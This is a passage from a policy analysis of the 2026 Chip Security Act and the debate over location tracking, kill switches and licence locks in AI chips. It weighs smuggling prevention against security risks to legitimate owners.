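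Within two years of enactment, and annually for three more years, the Secretary would have to study stronger mechanisms, including the expected cost of tampering with chips or otherwise circumventing the mechanisms "at scale". That estimate would be close to the per-chip figure that regulators lack today. The Secretary could then require stronger mechanisms within another two years, so a law passed in December 2026 might not put them in chips until the end of 2030.

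The Act states that none of its provisions direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a function that restricts where a chip works, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The original bill called for a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, but the 2026 text drops that item. The Act pursues only one of the two aims for hardware controls that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, described in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. It aims to find out whether a chip has been smuggled, but it does not include the licensing mechanism he also wants, which would make a smuggled chip stop working.

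The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Kasanmascheff found no comparable restrictions in the version the House had passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites anonymous sources who said that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to put the measure in the final package, and that its text had changed little. Congress had not yet released or passed that package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

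### Objections to tracking and to locks

Semiconductor companies first argued that tracking might not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology lobby TechNet and others asked the House committee to review technical feasibility thoroughly before any legislation, saying the requirements were burdensome and might not achieve their goals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that Nvidia itself had called software location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence further weakens the objection.

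However, locating chips is much easier when the customer wants to be audited than when the customer wants to hide them, and neither the H100 demonstration nor Fleet Intelligence's coverage is evidence about the harder case. The 2026 text partly meets the industry's request by giving the Secretary 210 days to assess possible mechanisms and report to Congress before the rule is due.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes locks on different grounds, arguing that a built-in means of disabling chips would itself be a vulnerability, "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so whoever took over such a function could do great harm. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and contrasts it with optional software that the user controls.

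Its historical example, the Clipper chip, only partly supports the argument. The flaw that Blaze published let users escape surveillance but did not let outsiders break in, so Clipper's central store of keys is the better parallel. Nvidia's customers already depend on Nvidia as a central authority for signed firmware. But they can decide when to install an update, whereas a chip with an expiring licence needs the authoriser's continuing cooperation.

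Chinese authorities raised the same worry from the buyer's side in 2025, when they questioned whether Nvidia's chips were secure. A buyer cannot easily prove that a chip contains no hidden function, and a US law requiring tracking gives buyers more reason to suspect one. Transformer described the risk that foreign customers will turn to suppliers such as Huawei, though it judged Huawei still far behind in quality and scale. Huizenga's text would let the Secretary waive the requirements, under certain conditions, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

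Supporters answer that a location check needs neither a kill switch nor a back door. It reveals a rough distance and none of the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that the check would use an attestation feature GPUs already have, so it would create no new weakness in the hardware. This is a good defence of delay checks, but not of an operating licence, which must be able to stop the chip to be of any use against a smuggler.

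Fleet Intelligence is weak against smugglers because users can delete it, but this also makes it safe for those users. If Nvidia's cloud service were compromised, an operator could remove the agent the same day and lose only some monitoring and perhaps its partner status. An owner whose chips had thousands of security blocks could not do the same if a hostile government took over the authoriser, or if the authoriser refused licences in a trade dispute. The higher the removal cost, the longer an honest owner is stuck with a control that somebody is abusing. A sealed enclosure that destroys the chip when opened would also prevent the owner from looking inside for a back door.

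Designers can reduce this conflict but not remove it. Requiring several independent authorities to approve any change to the control would make a takeover harder. Longer licences would protect owners from a short outage or dispute. A chip with a 90-day licence would keep running through a month in which the authoriser issued no licences, but a smuggled chip with a new licence would also run for 90 days.
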